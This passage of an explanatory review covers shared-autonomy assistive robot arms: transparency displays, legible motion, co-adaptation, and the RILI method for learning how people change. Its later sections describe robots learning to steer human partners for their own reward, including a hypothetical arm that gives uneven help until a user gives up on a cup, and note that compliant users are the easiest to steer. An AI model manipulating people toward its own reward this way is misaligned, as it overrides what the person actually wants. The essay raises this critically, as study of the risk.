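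For example, suppose the screen shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, and the person gives a push of size 1 that brings the arm equally close to both. In the standard model, this push leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the new model, with the human rationality parameter set to 1, the probability of the fork drops to about 69%. The person can see that the robot favours the fork and is still pushing, which suggests that they want something else. If the person lets go instead, the published formulas leave the probabilities unchanged, but the robot's share of control rises step by step to a maximum.

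Twelve people then used three versions of the robot to fetch salt or pepper, bring a can of soda to a mug and place a fork or spoon by a plate. The first version had no display, the second added the display to standard software, and the third combined the display with the new method. People gave significantly fewer inputs with the third version on all three tasks, and rated it higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The new method includes the changed model of the person and the rule that raises the robot's share when the person lets go, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

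Percentages on a screen are also a fixed convention, though an easy one. *LIMIT* (2023), another project from the lab, lets an interface learn which signals to display while the person learns to read them. It favours signals closely tied to what the person does next. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025), a review of his group's work, Losey treats all of this as "learning as communication", in which people teach better once they know what the robot has and hasn't learned.

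### Transparency since 2026

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, return to motion as the signal. Their robot exaggerates its path so that the person can see which goal it has inferred and let go of the joystick. They describe this as the first use of legible motion in shared autonomy, meaning motion that makes its goal obvious, but the method is very close to the 2022 one. It scores a movement by how much better it fits the inferred goal than the most similar rival goal. With two candidate goals, this ranks movements in the same order as Jonnavittula and Losey's fraction. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues add the score to a measure of progress instead of limiting lost progress.

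To test the effect on understanding, they had twenty people steer a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects on a screen. The software paused halfway, and participants said whether they thought the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they said it had understood in 38% of trials and named its inferred goal correctly in 54%, barely better than chance. With moderate exaggeration both figures rose to 96%, and with strong exaggeration to 99%. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive.

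In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Exaggeration reduced their joystick effort by 27%, although each reach took slightly longer. People responded to the robot within a single reach, so these studies don't test whether they would learn a convention and use it later.

Neither study tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that a clear, forceful movement towards the wrong object could be harder to resist. This is a real concern because, in the notation used here, β never falls below 0.4 in their experiments, even when the robot is unsure, and can reach 0.8 while the person is steering. If the person lets go, the robot takes over completely.

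Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared ways of telling people the robot's guess while keeping its software the same. Twenty-five people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling with a robot arm. In different trials, a tablet either marked the most likely object with a box or showed every candidate with a confidence score, or a voice gave the same information through headphones. In the baseline, the robot assisted without revealing its guess.

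All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the person's goal. They also reduced how often the guess changed, which the researchers used as a measure of corrections. The four did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the full set of probabilities had no detectable benefit over naming only the most likely object.

Trust was less predictable. Only the single box increased it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the more cluttered recycling task. Preferences also changed with the task. For the shelves, 52% of participants liked the full visual display best and 24% the single box. For the recycling, 48% liked the box best and 16% the full display. One participant said they hadn't looked at the numbers during the recycling.

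## What changes when person and robot adapt to each other

With SARI only the robot learns, and with the conventions method only the person does. In a home, both would soon adapt. Someone who opens the fridge with a robot arm every morning gets used to its help and steers the arm differently, which changes the recordings the robot learns from. This mutual adjustment is called co-adaptation.

A good reason to let only one side adapt is that two learners can do worse than one. Suppose a person uses "up" to mean the notepad, while the robot takes it to mean the marker. If only the person switches after a failure, the two agree on the next attempt. If both switch after every failure, they never agree. If each switches with a probability of one half, they need two more attempts on average. People are cleverer than this invented example assumes.

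### When the person lets go

The SARI paper acknowledges that its method doesn't account for co-adaptation. Once people trust the robot to recognise a task, they may stop using the joystick and let the robot do the work. This had already begun to happen in Jonnavittula and Losey's 2021 study, where one participant said that "by the end I didn't provide any assistance".

SARI is meant to spare the user from giving commands, but it learns by predicting those commands, and once the user stops giving them there are none to predict. Jonnavittula and colleagues do not mention removing moments when the joystick was idle from the recordings. If those moments stay in, each one is recorded as a command to stay still.

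The likely consequence is an inference from SARI's training loss, not a result the researchers report. A policy trained on squared error learns the average command for a given situation. Suppose the robot has six recordings in which the person pushed towards the fridge at full speed, and six in which they let the robot do it. If v is the predicted speed as a fraction of full speed, the total error is

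6(1 − v)² + 6v²

which is smallest at v = 0.5. The robot has learned to move at half speed. Six more recordings without input would bring it down to a third. The researchers also add five noisy copies of every sample, but the noise averages zero, so it wouldn't correct the speed.

Blending slows the arm further, because when the person gives no input, the arm moves at β times the robot's chosen speed. With β at 0.6, it would move at 60% of full speed before the robot learned from the idle recordings and at 30% afterwards. The person would then probably start pushing again, which would add full-speed recordings and restore some of the assistance. So the assistance might fade and recover repeatedly instead of failing outright.

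The encoder could make this worse. It receives the person's commands so far, so it may learn to distinguish sessions with steering from sessions without it. The policy would then predict full speed for someone who is pushing and almost no movement for someone who has let go, even though people need the robot to move when they let go.

The 2021 study is somewhat reassuring about the short term, because the drawer model trained on six attempts still reduced effort even though some of those attempts were presumably assisted. But nine attempts are too few to show what happens after months of use. Less effort also meant less steering, so the more the robot reduced effort, the less it could learn from its next recordings.

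### Saving only the corrections

Jonnavittula and colleagues suggest storing a session only if the person corrected the robot, though they did not test this. This would exclude sessions with no input, but a 20-second reach with a two-second correction could still add 18 seconds of idle joystick readings to the data. Discarding idle moments would deal with the false zeros more directly than discarding whole sessions.

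Keeping only corrected sessions would also give the robot unrepresentative data. Suppose it has six recordings of ordinary trips to the fridge and then makes 100 more trips, ten of which need correcting because a chair is in the way. It would have ten recordings of detours and six of ordinary trips, although fewer than one trip in ten involved a detour. SARI's networks don't receive the chair's position, so the robot might start taking the detour even when the chair is gone.

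Some corrections are needed only because the robot made a mistake. Tao and colleagues describe an arm that hit a shelf above a cup because its training had not included the shelf, so the user had to steer it back down. A robot that learned from the whole path could learn to repeat this detour. SARI is less exposed to this problem because it imitates the person's commands, not the path the arm took. ILSA, Tao and colleagues' system, removes such detours, but it assumes that the person wanted a direct path, which would be wrong if they were steering around something.

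Another option is to train SARI on how the arm actually moved. ILSA partly does this, carrying out the robot's planned movement as long as the person pushes within about 60° of it, but it still requires a push. If SARI learned from movements made while the joystick was idle, it would be using the robot's own choices as evidence of what the person wants, which is the feedback loop that SARI's designers tried to avoid. A person who lets go may be happy with the movement, but they might also be tired or looking the other way.

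A robot could get cleaner evidence by occasionally switching its assistance off, perhaps on one fridge trip in ten, to see how the user steers without help. This would take the user some extra effort and would need testing.

### Using the person's adaptation

Other researchers have designed robots to make use of the person's adaptation. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues had a robot estimate how willing a person was to change their approach. The robot guided adaptable people towards a better strategy, sometimes against their initial preference, and followed stubborn people to keep their trust. In an experiment, teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the person, and trust remained high.

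That approach relies on a particular model of how people adapt. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) instead have the robot learn how each person changes. Their method, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), is for a robot that interacts with people over many rounds. In their main example, a person and a robot each add a block to their own tower, and the robot gets a higher reward if it picks the same block as the person.

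The person's strategy, z, is their plan for the current round, such as taking the orange block. It stays the same within a round and changes between rounds according to a rule:

z_{i+1} = f_p(z_i, τ_i)

Here τ_i is what happened in round i, and p is the kind of person. A competitive person might avoid the robot's last block, a collaborative one might copy it, and an independent one might ignore the robot. The robot observes only its own positions, movements and rewards, not z or p.

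First, a neural network estimates z from the round that just ended. Nobody labels the strategies, so a second network checks the estimate by reconstructing the robot's rewards from it. For example, if the robot reached for the red block and got a low reward, the estimate has to capture that the person chose something else.

The robot then uses its last four estimates of z to infer p, the way the person changes. From p and the latest round, it predicts the next strategy and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Training compares the rewards implied by the prediction with those the robot gets in the next round.

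Finally, the robot chooses its movements using the predicted strategy, the estimate of p and the uncertainty. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that lead to more reward. It maximises

Σ_i γ^i · R_i

where R_i is the expected reward in round i and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers future rounds, the robot can gain by sacrificing reward now to change what the person does next. Nobody has to program it to influence people.

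As an invented example, suppose the robot earns 1 per round for matching the person's block, or 1.5 if that block is also easy for the robot to reach. The person always copies the robot's previous choice and is about to take a block that is hard for the robot to reach. With γ = 0.9, matching the person in every round is worth 10 in total. If the robot takes the easy block now, it earns nothing this round, but the person takes the easy block from then on, and the total is 13.5. The robot therefore earns more by leading the person to the easy block.

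In one of Parekh and Losey's simulations, a robot chased a simulated player who moved around a circle. The player went clockwise if the robot had finished the last round inside the circle, and anticlockwise if it had finished outside. The robot learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which trapped the player near the starting point.

The researchers also derive a limit on how badly RILI should perform with new people. With costs scaled from 0 to 1, the average cost with new people is, with probability 1 − δ, at most the measured cost plus

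√[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

where N is the number of kinds of partner the robot has trained with and KL measures how far its estimates have moved from their starting assumptions. Even if KL were 0, training with 40 kinds of partner would leave a margin of about 0.26 at 95% confidence. The guarantee also applies only after the robot stops learning, and only to new people drawn from the same population. It therefore says little about two partners who keep changing each other.

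### Tag and towers

In the first user study, 22 people played tag against a virtual robot. They chose hiding places on the edge of a circle, moving at most a quarter of the way round each time, and the robot tried to reach them without seeing where they were. It kept what it had learned from one participant to the next, over 15,000 rounds in all. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI, an earlier method Losey co-developed that assumes everyone reacts by the same rule.

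To test whether the robot influenced people, Parekh and Losey counted how often participants hid in the upper half of the circle, which was closer to the robot's starting point. Over the last 1,000 rounds, participants hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. But the 22 participants played 15,000 rounds in total, an average of about 680 each. If they played roughly equal numbers of rounds, the last 1,000 came from only two people, which is weak evidence that the robot can influence people in general.

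The second study used a real robot arm and the block task. The researchers first trained each method for 10,000 rounds with simulated people, then had 11 participants play 30 rounds with each. RILI matched people's blocks significantly more often than LILI overall, and did better with 10 of the 11 participants. LILI chose the middle of the five blocks, a safe option, 86.7% of the time.

Parekh and Losey asked participants to choose a pattern and keep to it, so this study mainly tests whether the robot can adapt to people, not whether it can influence them. Still, people chose the middle block in 33.6% of rounds with LILI and 22% with RILI. At least part of the gap probably comes from two participants who chose to copy the robot's last choice and ended up taking the middle block along with LILI. Someone looking only at these two participants' choices might conclude that they liked the middle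 block.

### Alignment with a moving target

Neither study involved shared autonomy. More importantly, the robot received a reward based on its distance from the person's choice, so it had a running score of its performance. An assistive arm has no such score and must infer what the person wants, and co-adaptation makes this harder in several ways. What follows is an inference from the studies, not an argument Losey and his co-authors make.

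The help a person wants from a robot can change over time. They may first want help only with the fridge handle, then want the arm to do the whole job as they come to trust it. After a bad spill, they may want control back. A robot that perfectly reproduced last year's preferences could therefore be badly aligned with the same person today. SARI's error bounds don't cover these changes because they assume a fixed goal and a fixed way of steering towards it.

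The robot's behavior also affects the data it learns from. How often a person leaves the joystick idle depends partly on how well the robot has been driving. If the robot has taught a person the convention that left means "notepad", the person might push left without wanting the arm to go left. The robot would misinterpret that push if it treated it as a plain command.

Someone must also choose the convention. The definition assumes that several mappings are equally good, but they may not be for a particular user. A person with limited hand movement might find it easy to push the joystick left and painful to push it up. If the robot's mapping is fixed, the designer has decided who must make the effort to adapt. If both sides adapt, the convention may depend on who gives way first, and a person who needs the arm to eat can't easily wait for the robot to do so.

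### The case for influence, and its limits

In his 2025 review, Losey argues that influence can be useful, because robots that can predict how people will respond can guide them towards "mutually beneficial behaviors". He says this is especially useful while a robot is learning, because the robot can lead people towards behaviour it already knows how to respond to. He also describes newer work from his group in which the robot predicts the person's future actions and looks for movements that will maximise the team's performance, for example by getting people to drive safely.

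This has some merit. If the arm can hold a cup securely by the handle but often drops it when gripping the rim, guiding the person towards the handle helps them both. A robot also can't really avoid influencing people altogether, as LILI's middle block shows.

A robot could tell the person what it is doing instead of quietly steering them, but Losey reports that communication isn't always worth the effort. Designers have to create the signals, and users have to interpret them. In a game-theoretic analysis, his group found that communication isn't worthwhile when it could barely improve performance or when the person struggles to understand the robot. The conventions study fits both cases. There was less to teach when the objects were far apart, and the participant who fought the robot's demonstrations spent effort on the communication but didn't benefit from it.

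Daily use should change that calculation, because a person may need to learn a signal only once. If learning it takes ten minutes and then saves five seconds per reach, the person recovers that time after 120 reaches, or 12 days at ten reaches a day. The effort still matters if the signals keep changing or the person is too tired to attend to them.

The more serious objection to influence is that it helps only if the robot's reward already matches what the person wants. RILI maximises the robot's reward. In the tower study, that reward included a bonus when the person took the block on their right, because the matching block was the easiest for the robot to grab. The reward didn't account for which block the person preferred. This hardly matters with coloured blocks, but RILI would maximise a wrong reward in the same way when the consequences were serious.

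If designers rewarded an assistive arm for reducing joystick use, the arm might learn to help smoothly with the near cup and sluggishly with the far one, until the person stopped reaching for the far one. Joystick use would fall, and it would look from the recordings as if the person wanted the near cup, even though the robot's uneven help had led them to choose it.

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot follows people who resist it, which offers some protection against being steered but protects stubborn people best. Someone who gives way easily, perhaps because pushing back is exhausting, would be the easiest to steer.

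Losey's review does not address this objection directly. Aiming for the team's performance sounds better than maximising the robot's reward, but someone still has to decide what counts as good performance for the person. The review's methods for learning what people want, such as asking them to rank several robot movements, are a possible starting point. A robot could collect these rankings before it began to influence anyone, so its steering would not have shaped them.

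The robot would need to keep asking people what they prefer, because preferences change. Someone who has used the near cup for a year may have come to prefer it, and their ranking could not show how much the robot influenced that preference.
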